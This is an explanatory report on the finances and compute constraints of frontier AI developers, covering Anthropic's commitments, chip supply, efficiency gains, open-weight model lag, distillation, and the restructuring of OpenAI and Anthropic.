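| Total | Reported in 2026 | What it adds up |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | September | Deals with six suppliers, from a confidential draft of the prospectus |
| $542–567 billion | October | $417 billion of agreements, plus Google chips due in 2028–2031 |
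| $782–807 billion | October | All the deals that the public prospectus describes, plus the same Google chips |
| $895.4 billion | 2 November | Purchase commitments and leases, without those Google chips |
| $900.9 billion | 10 November | The same, updated |

Part of the difference comes from timing, because Anthropic kept signing contracts. Between the September draft and the November filings, the minimum it owes Microsoft rose from $31.4 billion to $44.9 billion, and the maximum it may pay SpaceXAI rose from $84.5 billion to $120.5 billion.

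Another part comes from adding together different kinds of promise. CNA's figures for the six suppliers add up to almost exactly $518 billion, but they combine minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, lease payments on Broadcom equipment, the maximum for SpaceXAI and an estimate for the chip maker AMD. Anthropic will owe at least the minimums and may never reach the maximum, so it could pay more or less than the total. The three minimums and the Broadcom leases make up 80% of the total, which matches the widely quoted statement that about 80% of the $518 billion is firm.

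Leases also cause confusion because some totals leave them out. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments were $265.6 billion at the end of June, excluding equipment leases such as the $161.2 billion it owes on the Broadcom equipment.

Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total is also subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and permits. That leaves about 76% firm, close to the 80% for the smaller total. But the $895.4 billion excludes $125 billion to $150 billion of Google chips that Anthropic expects to receive between 2028 and 2031.

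How soon the money is due matters more than the total. According to Infobae, Anthropic owes $69.8 billion in compute payments in the year to September 2027 and a total of $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Between those two dates, it must pay an average of about $116 billion a year. Its third-quarter revenue was $68 billion at an annual rate, and would have to grow by about 70% to equal those payments.

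If Anthropic's revenue stopped growing and its other costs stayed at their third-quarter level of about $30 billion a year, it would fall short by about $32 billion in the first year and $78 billion in each later year. The $237 billion would then run out in 2030. This rough estimate ignores interest, further short-term compute and any contracts Anthropic could cancel. On these figures, Anthropic could pay its bills for more than three years without growth, but it could not keep expanding.

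Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) points out that late deliveries are a further risk, because Anthropic would lose revenue it needs for these payments.

### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Developers raise part of their money from their own suppliers. In 2023 Amazon and Google agreed to invest a combined $6 billion in Anthropic, and Muppidi and Huang report that Anthropic spent much of the money on the two companies' cloud services.

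Suppose a supplier invests $1 billion in a developer, which spends it all on computing from the supplier. If that computing costs $0.5 billion to provide, the supplier has paid a net $0.5 billion for shares worth $1 billion, so it can accept a higher valuation than an ordinary investor would. It also gains a large customer.

These arrangements have become larger and more complicated. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, reports that Amazon's accounts include $8.0 billion of convertible notes, an option to invest up to $5.0 billion more, and a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers compute. CNA reports that AMD has committed to buying up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares and expects to supply more than $20 billion of computing capacity.

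Broadcom goes further still by covering part of the lenders' potential losses. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026) describes a $63 billion deal, announced in October, in which banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company that buys Broadcom equipment and leases it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the amount still owed, Broadcom pays the difference. For example, if Anthropic stopped paying with $40 billion outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would owe $9 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion. The lenders might find it hard to lease the equipment to anyone else because it is built around Google's specialised chips, which fewer customers can use than Nvidia's.

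Anthropic can also pay some of its rent to Broadcom with up to $42 billion in convertible notes, which carry 9% interest. This financing becomes more expensive if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, because the interest rises to 13% and Broadcom may then convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price.

Money from suppliers is less useful to a developer than money from a public share sale, because suppliers often tie it to purchases of their own equipment. Anthropic has said that raising money from the public could give it more freedom in choosing equipment. Supplier investment is also poor evidence that outside investors will keep funding AI, since a supplier may be investing partly to support its own sales. A fall in AI share prices can hurt suppliers and developers at once, leaving suppliers with less to invest when developers need it most.

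### How long frontier developers can outgrow the chip supply

OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20%, and the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half. Smaller developers, users of open-weight models, and systems that rank ads and social media posts probably account for much of the rest. These estimates are rough, partly because nobody knows how many of the chips sold by then were already running.

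Frontier developers can grow faster than the chip supply for a while by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's total grew about threefold in 2025. If the two largest developers start with 20% of the total and grow at OpenAI's rate while the total keeps tripling each year, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% in five. If several other developers grow as fast, they will all have to slow to the pace of the chip supply sooner.

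After that, frontier developers can grow only as fast as the total supply. Worldwide investment in AI chips and data centres was heading for $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output, and it already takes most of the large cloud companies' operating profits. Epoch AI calculates that continued fourfold growth would require this investment to more than double every year, even as chips improve. It considers this feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically by then.

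*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower compute growth would affect AI capability. It measures capability by the time horizon, which the research organisation METR defines as the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes successfully half the time. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, while R&D compute also grew exponentially.

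In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Researchers improve those methods by running experiments, so in the long run efficiency grows in proportion to the growth of experimental compute. If training and experiments each take a constant share of R&D compute, then

growth of the time horizon = c × growth of R&D compute

where both growth rates are logarithmic and c is a constant that the researchers estimate from past data. If R&D compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, its logarithmic rate would halve, and a time horizon that had doubled every seven months would double every fourteen. If it fell only to threefold, the rate at which the world's stock grew in 2025, the doubling time would lengthen to just under nine months.

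Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. On those projections, AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. The delay would be seven years for an 80% success rate. The dates depend on data that end in 2025, so the proportional relationship is the more lasting result.

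The evidence for it is limited. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two open-weight families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each with almost the same training methods throughout. A single slope linking compute to the time horizon explained about 91% of the variation within the groups they compared. But the gains flattened somewhat for the largest models, and adjusting for how efficiently each model had used its compute removed only part of the misfit.

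The model also assumes that experimental compute is the only input that limits better methods, which Whitfill and Wu could not settle. If researchers, or AI systems doing their work, can replace some of the compute, progress would slow less than the formula implies. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives a milder forecast, in which compute limits slow growth in the time horizon "somewhat" and more investment in methods partly offsets this.

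### Barrier, constraint or limit

There is strong evidence that capital is a barrier to entry. A newcomer would need billions of dollars a year for research compute alone. Money would not be enough by itself, because established developers have already reserved much of the capacity that will become available over the next few years.

In late 2026, Anthropic is limited more by chips and powered sites than by capital. Another billion dollars would gain it a week at ordinary prices, and less at the prices it pays for short-term compute. OpenAI may be shorter of money, since it cut its fundraising target in October, but its accounts are not public. Across the industry, extra money this year would mostly raise prices and move chips and researchers between companies. The same money would matter more by 2028 or 2029, once suppliers had time to build.

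Capital does not yet limit growth, as Anthropic's share sale shows. But compute cannot keep growing fourfold a year for long once frontier developers use most of the world's supply, which could happen around 2030 on Epoch AI's figures. Capital may run short earlier among the suppliers that borrow to build data centres. If customers' spending grows more slowly than developers expect, those suppliers will find it harder to borrow, and the limit will come sooner.

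## How a given level of capability gets cheaper, and who can then afford it

Competing with the best current models takes billions of dollars a year, but matching the best models from a few years ago costs far less. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) start from this example and work out who gains when training gets cheaper.

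### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues treat training as two conversions. A developer's money buys a number of computing operations, which depends on the price and speed of chips. The operations then produce a certain performance, such as accuracy on a test, which depends on the training methods. In symbols,

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

where f_h stands for the hardware and f_a for the methods. Both improve over time, so the same investment buys more performance each year. Pilz and colleagues call the combined relationship compute efficiency. When it rises, there are two effects:

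- The access effect is the fall in the investment needed to reach a given level of performance. More organisations can then reach that level.
- The performance effect is the rise in the performance that a given investment buys. Every developer benefits from it, including the one that spends the most.

The biggest spender is therefore the first to reach a new capability. A company with a moderate budget gets there later, and a university group later still, but by then the biggest spender has reached more advanced capabilities. This simple version assumes that each developer's spending stays constant, that better chips and methods help everyone equally, and that nobody can use a model someone else trained. Pilz and colleagues later relax all three assumptions, of which constant spending is the least realistic.

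Suppose training a model with some valuable capability costs $1 billion today, and the leading developer spends exactly that. Suppose also that the developer's budget grows 2.4-fold a year, as training costs have in the past.

| Years from now | Cost of today's capability if efficiency triples yearly | Cost if efficiency rises sixfold yearly | Leader's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 million | $1,000 million | $1.0 billion |
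| 1 | $333 million | $167 million | $2.4 billion |
| 2 | $111 million | $28 million | $5.8 billion |
| 3 | $37 million | $5 million | $13.8 billion |

If efficiency triples yearly, a follower whose budget for a training run stays at $37 million will be able to buy in three years what $1 billion buys today, a 27-fold gain. The leader will have the same better chips and methods but will spend $13.8 billion, and will get what would cost $373 billion today. The leader's effective compute will therefore grow from 27 times the follower's to 373 times.

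The gap widens because the leader's budget grows 2.4-fold a year. Better efficiency does not widen it, since it multiplies both sides equally. The follower starts about 1.7 years behind the leader and ends three years behind. If its budget grew as fast as the leader's, it would stay about 1.7 years behind.

A wider gap in compute does not always mean a wider gap in usefulness. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a leader gains almost nothing by spending more on that task, and followers catch up. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. But in direct competition, such as financial trading, whoever has even a slightly better model may take most of the profit.

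Many large companies and most governments could afford $37 million, and a well-funded start-up or a large research grant could cover $5 million. But these sums pay only for a final training run, and frontier developers use most of their research compute for other work.

### How fast efficiency is rising

Most published estimates cover only better methods, not cheaper chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the efficiency gain at two- to sixfold a year, based on a 2024 study. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* compares several estimates. In one, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold gain a year (confidence interval 1.8 to 6.3). Another, based on prices for using open-weight models of a fixed ability, is a 3.2-fold gain a year after removing the effect of better hardware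 (interval 1.5 to 6.8).

Pilz and colleagues report that chips also improved, with the computing power a dollar buys doubling about every two years, or growing 1.4-fold a year. Multiplying the two gains gives a total of roughly fourfold a year, which is between the two rates in the table. Developers that rent chips will have gained less in 2026, because rents rose that spring.

Prices for customers have fallen at a similar speed. Developers charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports a finding by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, that the price of using a model about as good as GPT-4 fell from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in three years. That is an average fall of 3.7-fold a year.

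The estimates disagree partly because researchers measure different things. In one check, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares older models with newer ones that matched them using less training compute. The compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 per year, with a median of about 10, but the researchers call the method "quite unreliable" because they found so few cases. Comparing finished models also counts every kind of reduction in compute, including any from training on a better model's output.

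How much compute better methods save also depends on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that a decade of better methods might reduce the compute needed for a very small run of 10¹⁶ FLOP by a factor of only 20, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 for the field. Most of the measured gain came from replacing an older network design with the Transformer, which today's language models use, and its advantage grows with the size of the run. A small university group may therefore gain less from better methods than a frontier developer does, whereas the simple version of the model assumes that everyone gains equally.

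### How far open-weight models trail

Anyone can test open-weight models, so they can be used to measure how far followers are behind. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. It compared them using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the frontier was not clearly better. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. An earlier version of the analysis found an average lag of three months for 2023 to October 2025.

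The lag also depends on when it is measured. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used a different index and counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December no better open-weight model was available, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

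These figures probably understate the gap. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. It also notes that leading companies do not release all their best models. A post on the LessWrong forum, *how far behind are open models*, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

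The lag is also longer for some abilities. Barry puts it at 6 to 7 months for computer security tasks in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Dario Amodei said in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

Open-weight models are free to download, but large ones are expensive to run. The parameters of Kimi K3, released in July 2026, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* reports that Mozilla's recommended set-up uses at least 64 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $1.1 million a year, although a smaller set-up may be enough for light use. The best open-weight model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the top of the index Mozilla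 used, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below. Users who cannot afford the larger machines can pay a hosting company by the token, or run a smaller model that lags the frontier by much more than four months.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) explains that the widely reported training cost of $5.576 million was for V3, the base model from which DeepSeek made R1. That figure excluded earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek later put the compute for R1's reinforcement learning at a further $294,000. The figures come mostly from DeepSeek, and later analysts have questioned them.

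Even taken at face value, V3's $5.6 million cost was close to what the access effect predicts. Taboga cites an estimate of $79 million for training GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 21 months earlier. The fall from $79 million to $5.6 million is about 4.5-fold a year, close to the estimates above. V3 also scores higher than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, so the cost of reaching GPT-4's level had fallen somewhat faster.

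R1 is harder to explain this way, because it came out only a few months after o1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and speculatively guesses that o1 took ten times as much. The general trend wouldn't lead us to expect a tenfold saving so quickly. DeepSeek must have saved compute in some other way, unless the guess for o1 is far too high.

Investors treated the low cost as bad news for companies that sell computing equipment, because developers might buy fewer chips if good models needed so little compute. Between 24 and 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell 17.0%, while the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell only 1.5%. Developers went on to buy more chips, and Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later. One possible explanation is the performance effect, since a developer that learns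 to get more from each chip has a reason to use the savings on a better model. Cheaper models also attracted more use.

### Kimi K3 and the July 2026 sell-off

Kimi K3 reached the frontier but was not especially cheap. When Moonshot AI released it in July 2026, it ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score that independent testers publish. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, compared with $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

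But K3 used about twice as many tokens as a typical model on the same tests. Running the whole set cost $2,437 with K3, $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $5,631 with Claude Fable 5. Two slightly weaker models, Grok 4.5 and GLM-5.2, cost about $640 and $712. K3 was also the slowest of the models Taboga compared.

Share prices fell again, but different companies lost the most. The S&P 500 lost 1.5%, as it had in 2025, and Nvidia lost only 4.6%. The Chinese developers Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) and MiniMax lost 35.1% and 17.1%. Taboga thinks R1 had changed investors' view of how much compute AI needs, whereas they saw K3 as one more good supplier at existing prices. Another supplier would hurt companies that sell similar models and little else.

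The share prices cannot prove this, because companies were also reporting earnings during both periods. In July 2026, investors were also reassessing chip makers and reacting to renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga does not try to separate these causes and presents the falls as descriptive only.

K3 is nonetheless good evidence for both effects. Moonshot got within 95 days of the frontier by Raschka's measure, though its annual recurring revenue in June 2026 was about $300 million, less than 1% of Anthropic's rate in the third quarter. A few days after K3 came out, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 and took first place. Moonshot could afford to train K3 but not to run it for everyone who wanted it, and it had to stop accepting new subscribers for a time because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them.

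### Why a follower can pay less

Open-weight developers have stayed closer to the frontier than their budgets would suggest. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If efficiency rises fourfold a year and frontier budgets grow 2.4-fold, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget should be about a year behind. Epoch AI measured a lag of four to six months, which would fit a developer with a third to a half of the leader's budget. Followers therefore seem to need only a third to a fifth of what a leader using the same methods would spend. If public tests understate the lag by a factor of two, the true lag is eight to 12 months, and followers need at least about half as much as such a leader, perhaps nearly as much.

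Part of the saving comes from skipping failed experiments, because a leader's success shows others which approaches are worth trying. Researchers who change jobs also take technical details with them. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several developers built reasoning models within months of o1's release.

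Epoch AI doubts that copying alone could make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Leaders can copy from followers too, especially from open-weight models. A follower also needs time to work out what the leader did and train its own model, while the leader keeps improving. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend more on experiments than on final training runs, so they have not managed to copy everything.

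A follower can also train its model on a better model's answers, a practice called distillation. DeepSeek used R1's output to train smaller models, and one with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% on a mathematics test, almost as high as R1's 97.3%. The smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored 83.9% on that test and 28.9% on a harder one, where R1 scored 79.8%. Epoch AI concludes from this and other patchy evidence that distillation may reduce the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold. That agrees with the three- to fivefold saving estimated from the measured lag.

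Some of this copying may break the leader's rules. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 3.4 million of them to Moonshot, many on the kinds of tasks K3 later did best on. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data to train K3, and no court has ruled on the claims.

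Taboga gives two reasons why distillation has limits. Developers increasingly hide the steps by which a model reaches its answer, and these would be the most useful part to copy. Copied behaviour also tends to break down over long tasks. If an imitator has a probability ε of departing from the original's behaviour at each step, the probability that it does so at least once in T steps is

1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ

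If ε is 1%, this probability is about 10% for a 10-step task and 63% for a 100-step task. The original model learned through reinforcement how to recover from its own mistakes, but the imitator was trained mostly on the original's successes. It may therefore match the original on short tests but fall well short on long projects. To close that gap, a follower has to pay for its own reinforcement learning.

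### Whether frontier models are becoming a commodity

If followers can always catch up within months at a fraction of the cost, frontier models may become a commodity, which buyers choose on price because every supplier's version is about as good. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that this has already happened. He points out that most training data comes from the public internet and that DeepSeek published the techniques it used to save compute. OpenAI also made GPT-5 better than GPT-4.5 with less initial training compute, by doing more in the later stages of training. On this view, an expensive training run no longer protects a developer from competition.

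Grogan's most striking comparison does not hold up. He sets DeepSeek's cost of under $6 million against the $5 billion to $10 billion that Amodei had predicted for future training runs, and concludes that DeepSeek spent a thousandth as much for the same result. But DeepSeek's R1 matched an existing model, o1, which Epoch AI guesses took about ten times as much compute. GPT-5 is better evidence for Grogan's case, but it concerns only one kind of training, and OpenAI's total spending on compute has kept rising steeply.

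Customers' behaviour supports both sides. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to many different models. Taboga estimates that the share of its tokens going to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64% in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026. One start-up, Lindy, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. Over the same 18 months, however, use of the four companies' closed models on OpenRouter grew nearly 40-fold. Tom's Hardware reports that closed models took 96% of the revenue from models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. OpenRouter handles only a small part of the market, and most people who use Claude do so elsewhere.

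Taboga responds to the commodity argument by saying that the model is only part of what customers buy. They also want software built around it, enough computing capacity, and a supplier they can hold responsible if something goes wrong. Switching suppliers takes work too. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 fit this view, since the company kept most of its revenue after paying to serve its customers. Sellers of a commodity rarely keep that much, because competitors undercut them.

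But those accounts end just before K3's release. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that hardly anyone used R1 for valuable work, whereas K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. The dispute is therefore largely about performance ceilings, since a better model adds little on a routine task that a cheaper one already does well. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that the cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for such work. Customers with long or difficult projects still have a reason to pay for the best model.

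If routine work moves to cheaper models faster than new frontier models create work that only they can do, the leading developers will have less revenue to pay for the next increase in spending, and capital could limit growth before the supply of chips does.

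## How the need for capital changed organisations founded to build AI safely

OpenAI and Anthropic both began with the stated aim of making advanced AI safe and beneficial, and both now depend on investors. A founder with such a mission can start with money from people who share it. Once the work needs more compute than those people will pay for, the founder has to bring in investors who expect a return. These investors ask for a share of the profits and for rights that protect it, such as a say in any change to the company's structure. The people responsible for the mission then need the investors' agreement for decisions they used to make alone.

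An organisation can refuse the money, but then it has to stop competing at the frontier. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) describes how a venture capitalist offered to raise $100 million for EleutherAI, a charity that builds open-source AI, if it gave up its charitable status. EleutherAI declined the offer, which was over 30 times its annual budget, and no longer tries to build the largest open models.

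### OpenAI as a charity

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity with $1 billion in pledges, but it received only about $137 million in its first four years, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. The Chronicle attributes roughly a third of the money received to Elon Musk, one of the founders. *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (OPB, 2026) reports that he gave $38 million, which would be a little over a quarter.

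The mission helped OpenAI to hire. Greg Brockman, another founder, offered jobs to ten leading researchers at a fraction of what Google or Microsoft would have paid, and nine accepted. But the mission did not make chips much cheaper, and by OpenAI's account, its leaders realised in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year. Donors were giving an average of $34 million a year, so even $1 billion a year would have meant raising about 30 times as much.

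OpenAI has an interest in this account, because it makes the later change look unavoidable. But Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge in Musk's lawsuit over that change, saw evidence implying that he had thought of turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* reports that Brockman wrote in his journal that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start such a company and cut Musk out.

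In 2019 OpenAI, which was founded as a charity, set up a "capped-profit" company under the charity's board. Investors could receive up to a fixed multiple of what they put in (100 times for the first investors), and anything beyond that would go to the charity. Sam Altman, the chief executive, argued that OpenAI needed the new structure to raise enough money for advanced research.

Soon afterwards OpenAI released GPT-3 without its source code, which angered researchers who had valued the company's openness. But some people had already doubted the policy of openness on safety grounds. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, wrote in 2017 that it might prove important to keep some breakthroughs secure. Withholding the code is therefore weaker evidence of commercial drift than it may seem.

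### The 2025 recapitalisation

Microsoft became OpenAI's main investor. It had invested more than $13 billion since 2019 and reportedly had a claim to about 49% of the profits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*. OpenAI therefore had to negotiate with Microsoft when it wanted to replace the capped-profit structure. The two companies reached a provisional agreement in September 2025 and completed the deal in October. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft received 27% of the new company and access to OpenAI's technology until 2032. In return, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing. The deal also lifted long-standing restrictions on raising capital.

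OpenAI first planned to separate the company from the charity completely. In May 2025 it dropped that plan and said that the charity would stay in control and the company would become a public benefit corporation (OpenAI, 2025). The directors of such a company have to consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests.

The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept 26% of the company, and investors' profits are no longer capped. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the charity lost hundreds of billions of dollars in this exchange. Whether it did depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns.

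Suppose that investors' capped claims came to $500 billion in total and that investors were first in line.

| Total that OpenAI eventually pays out | Charity's part under the cap | Charity's part with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $676 billion | $176 billion | $176 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The charity gains from the exchange if OpenAI is moderately successful. It loses heavily if OpenAI becomes one of the most profitable companies in history, which is the outcome the cap was meant for. The example leaves out future share sales, which would reduce the charity's 26% stake.

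The foundation also kept several powers. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it appoints and can replace all of the company's directors. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes further terms from Delaware's attorney general, whose office had discussed the plan with OpenAI for nearly a year. The company's directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests on safety and security issues. A committee of the foundation can stop the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

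In its *November update*, Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, calls the outcome a substantial improvement on the original proposal but still contrary to the charity's mission. It also notes that the foundation's right to dismiss directors is not exclusive, whereas the attorney general said the foundation alone could remove them.

These powers have two weak points. First, nearly the same people sit on both boards, as Transformer points out, so the foundation's directors are mostly overseeing themselves. Second, the strict rule covers only safety and security. Decisions about how fast to grow, or how much computing capacity to order years ahead, may affect safety just as much, but directors can treat them as business decisions and weigh shareholders' interests.

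### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming among other things that it had breached a charitable trust. In May 2026 a nine-person jury took about two hours to find that he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted it, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

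So no court has decided whether OpenAI betrayed its founding purpose. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, the verdict form instructed jurors to skip that question if they found that the claims were filed too late. When Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring in 2025, she called it "a toss-up" whether a charitable trust had ever existed.

Musk announced an appeal but had not filed one by mid-October. He had asked the court for a separate final judgment on these claims, which would let him appeal before the rest of the case ends, but the court had not granted it. The remaining claims concern competition, including an allegation that OpenAI restricted its investors from backing rivals. The judge has expressed doubts about them because competition in AI is fierce, and in July she appointed a mediator to help settle the whole case. Musk's companies are also suing OpenAI in Texas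 over ChatGPT's place on the iPhone. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) reports that the trial will begin on 15 March 2027.

OpenAI's lawyers argued at the May trial that Musk's donations had no conditions attached, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). No court ruled on that argument, so a donor who wants a charity to remain one would be wise to put the condition in writing and act quickly if the charity breaks it.

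### The $30 million grant of 2017

Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, tried to influence OpenAI from the inside. In 2017 their foundation granted OpenAI $10 million a year for three years on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other member, was to oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance.

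Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) says that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to argue for alignment research (making AI systems do what people intend) and serious analysis of future policy problems. Open Philanthropy expected that if AI transformed society within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than organisations working only on reducing risk. Open Philanthropy also hoped to get to know leading researchers and to learn which safety work was worth funding.

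The two organisations were already close. Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this. These ties made cooperation easier but made it harder for Open Philanthropy to judge OpenAI independently.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant was too small to matter to OpenAI, which must instead have wanted the approval of a funder known for its concern about AI risk. By his count, the grant exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other grants for AI safety combined. The grant was 3% of the $1 billion pledged to OpenAI, but it equalled more than a fifth of what OpenAI received from donors in its first four years, so it mattered more than a comparison with the pledge would suggest. However,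 a comment in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports part of Hoffman's argument, describing Altman as inviting Open Philanthropy to join in without pressing for the money.

Karnofsky held the board seat for a few years. One participant in the same discussion says, in general terms, that he made room for safety concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them, but that it is hard to show what any board member changed.

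A $30 million grant could not buy that position now. It would pay for about five hours of the compute OpenAI planned to buy in 2026. Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) put OpenAI's value at $500 billion in October 2025, so $30 million would have bought 0.006% of its shares. Those shares would not have come with a board seat, because the foundation appoints the directors. The foundation could still give a seat to someone it trusted, but it has little reason to do so in exchange for a donation, since its planned stake in OpenAI was valued at more than $100 billion (Taylor, 2025, *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*).

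A grant also doesn't buy shares, so Tuna and Moskovitz had no stake in OpenAI when it became valuable. They gained one in Anthropic when Moskovitz joined its $124 million funding round in 2021, Forbes India reports. They have since moved that stake into a non-profit vehicle, which will put any significant return towards philanthropy.

### Anthropic's case for building frontier models

Anthropic has always been a company rather than a charity. Its seven founders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, left OpenAI in 2020 and started Anthropic the following year with investors' money. They reasoned that some dangerous behaviour appears only in the most capable models, and that a safety method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Researchers therefore need frontier models to study, and a company that trains its own can choose what to test and how to train. It can also set an example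 for rivals and have more influence on governments. Training frontier models costs billions of dollars, so Anthropic needs investors and paying customers.

Open Philanthropy used similar reasoning to justify its grant to OpenAI before Anthropic existed. Anthropic still makes a version of this argument. Its draft prospectus described frontier capability and safety as "mutually reinforcing", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

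Anthropic's argument is most convincing for research on how to train frontier models and on dangers that appear first in unreleased ones. Researchers who want to test a new safety method while training a model at full scale must control a very large amount of compute. But those who want to trace the calculations inside a finished model can often use an open-weight model that is some months behind the frontier, and outside groups can test a developer's newest model if the developer allows it.

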